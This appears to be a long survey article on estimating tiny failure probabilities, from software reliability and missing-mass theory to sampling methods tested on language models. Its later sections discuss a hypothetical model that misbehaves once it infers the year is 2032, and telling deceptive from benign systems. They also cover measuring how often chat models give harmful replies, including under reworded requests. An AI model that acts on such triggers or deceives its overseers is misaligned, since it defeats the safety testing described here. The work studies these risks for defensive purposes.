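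Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to estimate a very small failure probability if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs, and at one input a second the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Testers can get this estimate by measuring only the one-in-a-million failure rate of each version. But Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

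Nobody can establish that versions fail independently without the tests that assuming independence was meant to replace. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, independence predicts a joint failure once in about 10¹⁰ hours. The true rate might be once in 10⁷ hours, and a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures in either case. Where failures are common enough to study, the assumption has predicted them poorly. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute a model of joint failures but can never confirm one at failure rates this low.

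Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same verdict from a Bayesian direction. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model, the probability that it runs for a further t hours is

[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a,

where a and b describe the observer's beliefs before the test. An observer who starts from what they treat as complete ignorance has a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of a further clean run as long as the first is then exactly one half. To give even odds of surviving another billion hours, the program must already have survived a billion.

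Prior beliefs can make up for missing test data, but the result then depends almost entirely on them. With a = 1, the median time to failure is b before the test and b + t₀ after it, so testing raises the median only by the length of the test. Someone who wants a median of a million hours and can test for a thousand must start with a prior median of 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next project falls short. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps a little. They concluded that no solution existed for software of any complexity, and that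 better statistics would not provide one because there is too little evidence. One alternative is to design the whole plant so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, whatever evidence its makers offered.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the message still valid. Requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in 10⁹, compared with one in 10⁷ for Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its makers can collect.

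Faster computers had raised that limit by making enormous simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that as statistical doubt shrinks, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle that judges each output begin to dominate. For example, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a simulator omits the mechanism by which an action would cause harm, and that if it is omitted, the action's real risk is 1 percent. The overall probability of harm is then at least 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, and no number of clean simulated runs can lower it to one in a million.

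### Events that nobody has seen

A record with no catastrophes gives an upper bound on the risk but doesn't show how far below that bound the risk lies. Statisticians have studied a general version of this problem since the 1950s. Given n independent samples from an unknown distribution over many possible outcomes, the missing mass is the total probability of the outcomes that have not appeared, which is the chance that the next sample is a new outcome.

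The usual estimate of the missing mass is the Good–Turing estimator, the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once divided by the sample size n. If a million incident reports contain 20 types of accident that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is 20 in a million. This works because a report is new relative to all the others only if it is the sole example of its type, so the share of one-off reports is the share that are new in this sense. On average, the estimator exactly equals the average missing mass of a sample with one fewer draw.

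Early theorems about the Good–Turing estimator bounded its additive error. Such a bound is of little use for a rare event, since the estimator can return only zero or a multiple of 1/n. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however much data it has.

A simple example of theirs shows part of the difficulty. Suppose the first outcome has probability 1 − 1/n² under one distribution and 1 − 1/(100n²) under another. With n = 1,000, the missing mass is 10⁻⁶ in one case and 10⁻⁸ in the other if the sample contains only the first outcome. A thousand draws will almost certainly all be the first outcome under either distribution, so the estimator gives the same answer for both. An answer of 10⁻⁷ is wrong by a factor of ten either way, and replacing the 100 with a larger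 number makes the error as large as one likes.

The distributions in this example change as n grows, but collecting more data does not guarantee a small relative error even when the distribution is fixed. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that for every estimator, there is a fixed distribution on which the relative error exceeds a set amount, with at least a set probability, at infinitely many sample sizes.

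Their proof begins with a geometric distribution, in which outcome 1 has probability 1/2, outcome 2 has 1/4, outcome 3 has 1/8, and so on. It then splits each probability after the first between two outcomes, giving a quarter to one and three quarters to the other. The estimator is given everything about the resulting distribution except which outcome in each pair has the larger probability.

The first pair, outcomes 2 and 3, has a total probability of 4/16. In world A, outcome 2 has probability 1/16 and outcome 3 has 3/16, and in world B these are swapped. All later outcomes together have another 4/16. If a sample contains only outcomes 1 and 2, the missing mass is 3/16 + 4/16 = 7/16 in world A and 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 in world B. These differ by a factor of 7/5, and the same factor appears if the sample stops halfway through any later pair.

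The next step is a coupling, which draws from both worlds at once so that each sequence has its proper distribution but the two agree as often as possible. The draws always match on outcomes before the disputed pair and match half the time within it. Mossel and Ohannessian then consider the event that every draw matches and that the sample includes every outcome up to the first member of the pair and none beyond it. They start with 13 draws and double the sample size from one pair to the next, while the probability of drawing an outcome beyond the pair halves. The expected number of draws that would prevent the event therefore stays constant, and the event has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 however far out the pair lies.

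When that event happens, the estimator has the same sample in both worlds and returns the same number, which can't be within a sixth of both missing masses, so it fails in at least one world. The event is likely enough that the estimator must fail with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 in one of the two worlds. An adversary who knows the estimator picks that world's split for the first pair, then does the same for the second pair at 26 draws, the third at 52, and so on. Each choice works whatever the later choices are, so together they define a single distribution on which the estimator fails at least that often at every one of these sample sizes.

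The theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.0001 with a probability of more than 0.0001, and Mossel and Ohannessian say that they did not try to improve these constants. Their construction shows that data alone can't make the relative error shrink towards zero, but it doesn't rule out an estimator that is always within 40 percent of the truth. The thousandfold errors that worry a guardrail's designers come from the simpler example, in which the event is too rare for their sample.

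Learning in relative error becomes possible again under some assumptions about the distribution. Good–Turing works in relative error if the tail is heavy, meaning that the probabilities of successive outcomes fall off slowly, for instance as a power law. With probabilities proportional to 1/x², a million draws contain about 690 outcomes that appear once, and a count that large varies by only a few percent. Under the geometric distribution, the expected number of such outcomes stays near 1.4 however many draws there are, so the estimate keeps jumping between zero and several times the right value. Good–Turing succeeds even if the tail is only slightly heavier than geometric.

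Lighter tails are manageable if the analyst knows the distribution's family. Mossel and Ohannessian show that for a geometric distribution with an unknown rate, estimating the rate from the common outcomes and calculating the tail from it gives an estimate with small relative error. All the information about the rare outcomes then comes from the assumed formula. They also extend the impossibility result to continuous quantities, so without such an assumption an analyst can't reliably estimate from past floods the chance that the next one exceeds them all.

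For catastrophes, both kinds of assumption concern a region with no data to check them against. The missing mass is the total probability of all unseen events, so even with a perfect estimate of it, we wouldn't know how much belongs to one particular disaster.

### When the model is fully known

Suppose we have a complete simulator, so data are not the problem. The simulator is a circuit that takes n random bits and outputs 1 if a catastrophe happens. The catastrophe probability p is the fraction of inputs that produce a 1, which computer scientists call the circuit's acceptance probability. Estimating p to within 0.01 still takes only 18,400 random inputs, however complicated the circuit is.

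Relative estimates can be very hard to compute. An estimate within any finite factor of p must be zero when p is zero and positive otherwise, so it shows whether any input leads to catastrophe. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem. In its best-known form, 3-SAT, the circuit is a formula made of clauses, each true when at least one of three variables or their negations is true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

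The converse nearly holds, because Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a fast way of solving satisfiability problems would also give fast relative estimates of the number of solutions. One later version adds random constraints to a formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. If none remain after about k constraints, the formula had roughly 2^k solutions. Relative estimation is therefore about as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, and exact counting appears to be harder than either.

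But NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle to a guardrail than it seems, because the reduction needs estimates that can distinguish extremely small probabilities from zero. For example, a formula with 300 variables and one solution has p = 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. A guardrail with a threshold of one in a million doesn't need to do this. It might need to distinguish a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ from one of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and ten million random inputs are enough for that, whatever the circuit's size. On average, they contain 20 catastrophes in the first case and 5 in the second, so refusing at 11 or more gives the right answer about 99 percent of the time.

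The difficulty returns when the question is conditional, as harm queries are. If the situation has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model, simple sampling discards 9,999 of every 10,000 runs, so getting the 44 million useful runs requires 440 billion runs in total. A situation described by a hundred independent yes-or-no details may have a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

*Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) proves that no algorithm avoids this much computation in every Bayesian network, even when the guarantee is only for additive error. A simple example uses a 3-SAT formula whose n variables are fair coins, one extra coin A, and n + 10 further coins. The evidence E is that either A is heads and the formula is satisfied, or A is tails and all the further coins are heads.

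If the formula has no solution, E can occur only when A is tails, so the probability of heads given E is zero. If it has at least one solution, E is at least 1,024 times as likely to occur with heads as with tails, so the probability is above 0.999. Conditioning on a rare event has increased the tiny difference between no solutions and one to almost 1, so any estimate with an additive error below 0.49 is enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

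However, Dagum and Luby later gave an algorithm that guarantees a relative error and runs quickly on a large class of networks (*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, 1997). It requires that no entry in the network's tables be close to zero and that the evidence consist of only a few variables. Under those conditions, none of the events involved can be very rare. For example, five observed variables with table entries of at least 0.1 have a joint probability of at least 10⁻⁵. A network that models one-in-a-million accidents and has hundreds of observed variables satisfies neither condition.

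### An exception for listed causes

Relative accuracy is feasible for extremely rare events when somebody can list the ways they happen. Suppose that harm occurs if all the conditions in at least one of m known combinations hold. This is an "or" of several "ands", which logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF). Safety engineers' fault trees reduce to the same form. If the basic conditions are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of its conditions' probabilities. The sum S of these products counts overlaps more than once, so p is at most S, but it is at least S/m.

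Richard Karp and Michael Luby used this in the 1980s to build a sampling scheme whose cost doesn't depend on p. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one combination, with probability proportional to its own probability.
2. Draw a random state of the system in which that combination holds.
3. Score 1 if no combination earlier in the list also holds in that state, and 0 otherwise.

Each harmful state scores only through the first combination in the list that it satisfies, so the average score is p/S. This average is at least 1/m, so scores are common. Multiplying the estimated average by S gives an estimate of p with the same relative error. With 100 combinations, the Chernoff formula gives a requirement of at most 4,400 rounds for a 50 percent error at 95 percent confidence, whether p is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰.

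This doesn't contradict the hardness of satisfiability, because here it is easy to tell whether the probability is zero. Harm is possible if any listed combination is possible. A 3-SAT formula is the negation of a DNF formula, so the scheme can estimate to within 1 percent the chance that a random assignment fails to satisfy it. If that chance is close to 1, the chance that it does satisfy the formula could still be zero or several parts in a thousand. The scheme also misses any harmful combination that isn't on its list, and a trained neural network doesn't come with such a list.

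### What fell in October 2026

NP-hardness excludes fast algorithms, if P and NP differ, but doesn't indicate how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time as a polynomial factor multiplied by

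2^(O(n log log n/√log n)),

whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm covers clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions, so it yields the exact probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis as well, and also counts solutions.

Any lower bound on the computation needed to estimate probabilities is no longer supported if it assumed the hypothesis. In 2010, for example, Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag used the hypothesis to argue that exact inference in Bayesian networks can be fast in general only if the networks' graphs are close to trees. Fortnow notes that such conclusions may still be true but now need another argument. Dagum and Luby's NP-hardness results still hold because they did not assume the hypothesis. P versus NP was still open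 when Fortnow returned to the subject in November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

The refutation doesn't reduce the computation needed for any real estimate. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that no version will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind today's practical solvers.

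A further obstacle for circuits is that the usual translation into 3-SAT adds one variable for every gate. A circuit with 1,000 input bits and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables, so an algorithm could take far fewer than 2^1,000,000 steps and still be slower than trying all 2^1,000 inputs. Fortnow points out that the result brings nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT also adds too many variables.

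### Estimates that are good enough

The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, but argues in an appendix to its post on tail risk that useful estimates may still be feasible. It again uses 3-SAT as its example. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so if the clauses were independent, it would satisfy all C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. For one formula in the appendix, with three clauses and five variables, this method gives 0.67, while the true probability is 0.625 (20 of 32 assignments).

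Looking at a formula's structure can improve such a guess. If one variable appears without negation in 20 clauses that otherwise share nothing, treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of 0.07 that all 20 hold. But the variable is true half the time, and all 20 clauses hold whenever it is, so the correct probability is just over 0.5. The Center describes two refinements that correct for imbalances like this, one based on the number of true variables and the other on linear regression.

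For a formula chosen at random, (7/8)^C is exactly right on average. But random formulas with 300 variables and 1,500 clauses have about 2,000 solutions on average, and nearly all of them have none. A few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions account for the whole average. Using the average as the estimate for each formula is therefore sensible for calculating expected losses, but its relative error is infinite for nearly every formula.

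The Center accepts estimates of this kind. In its example, a function on N inputs is equally likely to output 1 on a single input or on none, and no feasible computation can tell which. The Center considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate. If N is one million, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the true probability is either 10⁻⁶ or zero. A Bayesian without the computing power to settle the question would give the same answer. This standard is easier to meet than a guaranteed factor of two, because it requires only that the estimate make good use of what the estimator could find out.

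A reference class of random networks would be badly misleading for a trained network. The Center replies that training selected the network using a feasible amount of computation, so that amount was enough to obtain whatever information made the network dangerous. It hopes to run a second process alongside training that starts with the estimate for a random network and updates it with each piece of information that training uses. If an AI system sometimes deliberately decides to cause a catastrophe, the estimate should then reflect whatever led to that decision.

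The Center calls this its main hope but offers no proof. Training can put information into a network in a form that a second process can't read. The Center's goal is also easier to meet than a guardrail's. The Center wants to tell a deceptive system from a benign one, and it expects the deceptive system to behave catastrophically much more often, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a hundred might still separate them. A guardrail has to judge actions whose risks may be only a few times above or below its threshold.

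## Which methods estimate rare events well, and how well do they work on neural networks?

Plain sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a 10 percent standard error. Statisticians can often do the same with a few hundred or a few thousand runs if they know roughly how the event happens. For neural networks they seldom know this, and the results are worse. In a 2024 comparison on small language models, the best methods were typically wrong by a factor of about five for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The tests on larger models compare estimates with known frequencies only down to about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

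### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a proposal, a distribution under which the event is common, and weights them to correct for the change of distribution. Each outcome x gets the weight f(x)/g(x), where f is the probability density under the original distribution and g is the density under the proposal. An outcome that the proposal makes a thousand times more likely therefore counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate of p is the total weight of the draws in which the event happened, divided by the total number of draws. This estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every outcome in the event.

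Take a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the event be that it exceeds 4.75. The probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw from a normal distribution with its mean shifted to 4.75, so that about half the draws exceed 4.75.
2. Give each draw y the weight e^(11.28 − 4.75y), which is the ratio of the two bell curves at y. A draw of 4.75 has a weight of 1.26 × 10⁻⁵, and a draw of 5.75 has a weight of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.
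3. Add up the weights of the draws above 4.75 and divide by the number of draws.

The standard deviation of one draw's contribution is about 2.3p, compared with about 1,000p in plain sampling. A 10 percent standard error therefore takes (2.32/0.1)² ≈ 540 draws instead of 100 million.

The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. For a threshold of 6, where p is about 10⁻⁹, the same method needs about 690 draws, while plain sampling would need 10¹¹. For a threshold of 7.03, where p is 10⁻¹², it needs about 810, while plain sampling would need 10¹⁴.

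Statisticians have two standards for this kind of performance. A method has bounded relative error if the standard deviation of one draw's contribution stays below a fixed multiple of p as p falls towards zero, so that the number of draws needed never exceeds some limit. The shifted normal just misses this standard, because the number keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the threshold. It does meet the weaker standard of logarithmic efficiency, which requires the number of draws to grow more slowly than any power of 1/p. If Y is the contribution of one draw, the formal condition is that

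ln E[Y²] / ln p²

tends to 1 as p tends to zero. For plain sampling the ratio is always one half.

A better proposal for the same event starts at 4.75 and decays exponentially at a rate of 4.75. Every draw lands in the event and the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate from a single draw has a standard error of about 8 percent of p. This proposal has bounded relative error. It works well because it closely resembles the ideal proposal, which is the original distribution restricted to the event. Under the ideal proposal, every weight equals p, so one draw would give the exact answer, but calculating the weight requires knowing p already.

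### A proposal that misses a route

Suppose harm also occurs when the variable falls below −3.72, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴, but the analyst doesn't know this. The true probability of harm is now about a hundred times higher. The analyst still draws 540 values from the normal distribution centred on 4.75 and gets an estimate near 10⁻⁶, with a reported standard error of 10 percent.

The estimator is still unbiased, because about one draw in 10¹⁷ would fall below −3.72, and its weight of several trillion would be enough to make the average over all possible runs correct. In practice no such draw appears, so every run gives an estimate a hundred times too low. The analyst can't detect the problem from the standard error, which is calculated from the same draws, or by repeating the procedure, which gives the same answer.

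One precaution is to take some of the draws from the original distribution. If half come from there, no weight can exceed 2. But each of those draws is no more likely to hit the missing route than a draw in plain sampling. If 270 of 540 draws come from the original distribution, the chance that any of the 270 falls below −3.72 is under 3 percent.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of easier ones. In the single-threshold example, levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 divide the event into six stages, each with a one in ten probability given that the variable has passed the previous level. The analyst starts with N ordinary draws and discards those below 1.28, which leaves about a tenth. They make ten copies of each survivor and spread the copies out with a random walk that follows the normal distribution but never goes below 1.28.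 They then raise the level to 2.33 and repeat. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive the six stages.

If the copies were independent, the relative variance would be 6 × 9/N, and a 10 percent standard error would require 5,400 draws per stage, or 32,400 in total. This total grows with the square of the number of stages, and therefore with the square of log(1/p), so the method is logarithmically efficient. Real applications need more draws because copies of the same survivor resemble each other.

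Splitting needs a score that measures how close each run has come to the event, but it doesn't need weights or a formula for a proposal. A poor score leads to the same failure as a poor proposal. For example, if harm can also occur below −3.72, the first cut at 1.28 discards every draw on that route, which is the more likely one.

### Extrapolation from the largest values

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate an event that hasn't occurred in any run. It concerns the largest values in a sample, and its central result is that for most familiar distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high level u follows approximately one formula:

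P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and shape ξ must be estimated from the data. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the variable has a maximum.

Suppose one run in a thousand exceeds u, and a catastrophe requires a value 10σ above u. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ with ξ = 0, 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ with ξ = 0.1, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ with ξ = 0.2, and zero with ξ = −0.1. After 100,000 runs, an analyst has about a hundred values above u to fit. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.1, so the analyst can't tell from the data which of these cases is right. The formula also assumes that the process behind the largest values in the sample is the one that produces the catastrophe.

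### What the neural-network tests estimate

All the experiments below estimate how often a model does something that a program can check, such as printing a certain word or writing a reply that a classifier labels harmful. The randomness comes from the choice of input or from the model's sampling, and the researchers can run the model as many times as their compute budget allows.

A guardrail, by contrast, estimates the probability of an event outside the network. If it gives a proposed action a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, running the network again just produces the same number. Importance sampling on the network's outputs would not reveal that the right figure was one in a thousand. Importance sampling could estimate how often the guardrail approves actions of some kind. It could also estimate a tiny probability within a simulator of the world, but that figure would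 inherit every error in the simulator.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They defined eight distributions of random input text, such as strings of English words or fragments of program code, with each token drawn independently. The event to be estimated was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequencies, and selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs. In that many random runs, a one-in-a-million event has a 94 percent chance of never appearing.

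Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one samples each input token more or less often depending on how much it raises the target's score on average. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high score for the target, so it can exploit combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, extrapolate from the network's activations rather than searching for inputs that produce the target. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other records the activity of the network's last hidden layer on n inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. That gives n² synthetic records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,000 inputs. If the two parts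 are independent and contribute equally to the event, about 1,000 inputs are enough to detect a one-in-a-million probability.

Wu and Hilton's main loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is p/q, the true probability divided by the estimate. It resembles the log-loss penalty for a rare event, but it omits the factor p, which makes that penalty tiny, and it inverts the ratio, so it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. They also report the mean squared error of the logarithm, which is shown in the table as a typical factor of error, averaged over the eight distributions.

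| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and its random-walk version overtook the simpler one as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. Results varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk's typical error ranged from a factor of 2.7 on a simple repeating prompt to about 10.5 on strings of capitalised programming words. With many more runs, the method that recombines activations improved but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, which suggests that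 the two parts it recombines aren't independent.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A developer facing an unknown probability wouldn't have those true probabilities to fit a curve to. However, the figures also include some error that doesn't come from the methods, because the reference values near 10⁻⁹ are based on only four or five occurrences each. Better sampling methods may also exist. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work, the team didn't try more advanced ones because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

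A typical error of a factor of five would be tolerable for a guardrail with a wide margin, but many individual errors are larger. The event was also very simple, since it was the output of a single token, which Wu and Hilton point out could be filtered out. Dangerous behaviour usually takes a long sequence of outputs.

### Harmful replies from chat models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model, which chooses its words partly at random, would write a harmful whole reply to a fixed request. Testing a request only once can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 such requests, a classifier labelled 1.6 percent of the answers harmful. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests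 received at least one answer labelled harmful.

The proposal in Angell and colleagues' method is a modified version of the same model that gives harmful answers more often. The weight of a reply is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. This weight is the product of one factor per token, so it can vary enormously. If the logarithm of each factor varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight of a 1,000-token reply would have a relative variance of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, and averaging it to within 10 percent would take 2.2 million samples. They therefore keep the modified model close to the original, and they use a subset of the requests to choose the version they expect to give the least variable estimates.

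With this proposal, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 plain samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, and its advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The checks don't extend to probabilities as small as one in a million. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ happens on average once in the 10,000 plain samples used as a reference, so the reference value is uncertain by a factor of several. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful reply. Some of their estimates are far below 10⁻⁴, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiment didn't test whether those are right. If the modified model rarely produces some type of harmful reply that the original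 produces once in 100,000 attempts, both importance sampling and the plain samples would probably miss it.

Classifier errors also limit the accuracy of these estimates. If the classifier wrongly labels one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, the estimate for a model with a true rate of one in a million will be about a hundred times too high. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers make mistakes, and that a capable model might produce harmful replies that the classifiers miss.

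Even an exact estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk from similar requests. Another model rewrote each of 309 requests in 25 ways without trying to evade the safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 1.4 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewrite. Testing only the original wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000 for someone who happened to use that rewrite.

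In a 2026 report, Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger saving, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete replies). They also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. As the blend approaches the original, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies falls roughly along a straight line. They measure the rate at blends where it is high enough to observe, then extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model.

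They gave Qwen 3 4B standard harmful requests and kept those it never complied with in 100 attempts. They then tested how well each method separated the requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. They scored each method by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen request from the first group a higher estimate than one from the second. This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, which is useful for finding the dangerous ones. The test did not measure the relative error of the estimates.

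The extrapolation is also long. With 100 rollouts at each blend, the lowest observable rate above zero is 1 percent, so reaching one in a million means extending the line over another four orders of magnitude. A 10 percent error in its slope would change the estimate by a factor of 2.5, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Their method beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they drew the samples from the less safe model itself, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues relied on.

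### Forecasting the worst request in deployment

Developers may test a model on thousands of requests and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes using extreme-value theory to forecast rare behavior among the billions from the smaller test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes the method in detail and tests it. For each test request, the developer calculates the probability P that the model responds in the unwanted way and converts it to the score −ln(−ln P). The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The developer fits a line to the highest scores, typically the top ten, and extends it to higher scores.

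Suppose one test request in 100 has a P above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a P above 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the worst request's −ln P by 1.5. Even if no test request has produced a failure, the worst of 100,000 requests should have a P of about 1.7 percent, and the worst of a million about 6.5 percent.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts are often accurate. In their main example, they forecast the worst case among 100 times as many requests as the test contained. However, calculating P for a whole reply takes a lot of compute. As Angell and colleagues note, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one fixed, handwritten reply. This leaves out every other harmful reply the model could give.

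Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts were too low on real requests for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The requests came from user conversations marked as toxic, and the unwanted behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 requests was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst case among 2,050 others.

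Their analysis separates the forecast error by source. The highest scores in a small test vary by chance, which tends to make the forecast too high when points are placed on the line in the usual way. If the true curve bends, the forecast can err in either direction. If deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks, the forecast is too low. They built an artificial example in which specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of requests. A test of 44 requests would contain no attacks about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one about 94 percent of the time. When the test contains no attacks, the line describes only ordinary requests, and fitting it differently would not help.

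Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the artificial example, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and the error itself nearly eightfold. On the real requests, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2 and the error by 1.8. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a poorer measure of risk.

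Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with their own estimates. If a share F of requests has a probability of harm below some level, the chance that at least one of n requests has a probability above that level is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 rewritten requests and predicted the other 70 percent well. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request were almost certainly in both groups. This made the test easier than forecasting new kinds of request.

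### Estimating without finding a bad input

Importance sampling and splitting work only if they find inputs that cause the failure. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability from the structure of the network instead, because some of these inputs may exist but be impossible to find. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could give the model newspaper articles with changed dates, but a capable model would probably detect other details that didn't fit.

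Cryptographic hash functions provide a cleaner case. They turn any input into a string of bits that looks random, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the string to an input. Suppose a model fails when the hash of its input begins with 100 zeros. No feasible search would find such an input, but anyone who reads the network's structure and treats the hash as random can estimate the probability as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

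A structural method would also make the testers' job easier, because they would need only a distribution of articles that includes some convincing ones, rather than one convincing article from 2032. They could, for instance, fill in the president's name and other details at random. If three neurons each activate when a particular detail is right, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an algorithm that examined the network could detect the combination without being given an article that triggers it.

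The Center's researchers conjecture that, for anything sampling can estimate, some method based on structure should do at least as well with the same computation, provided the method also has access to the process that produced the network. The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

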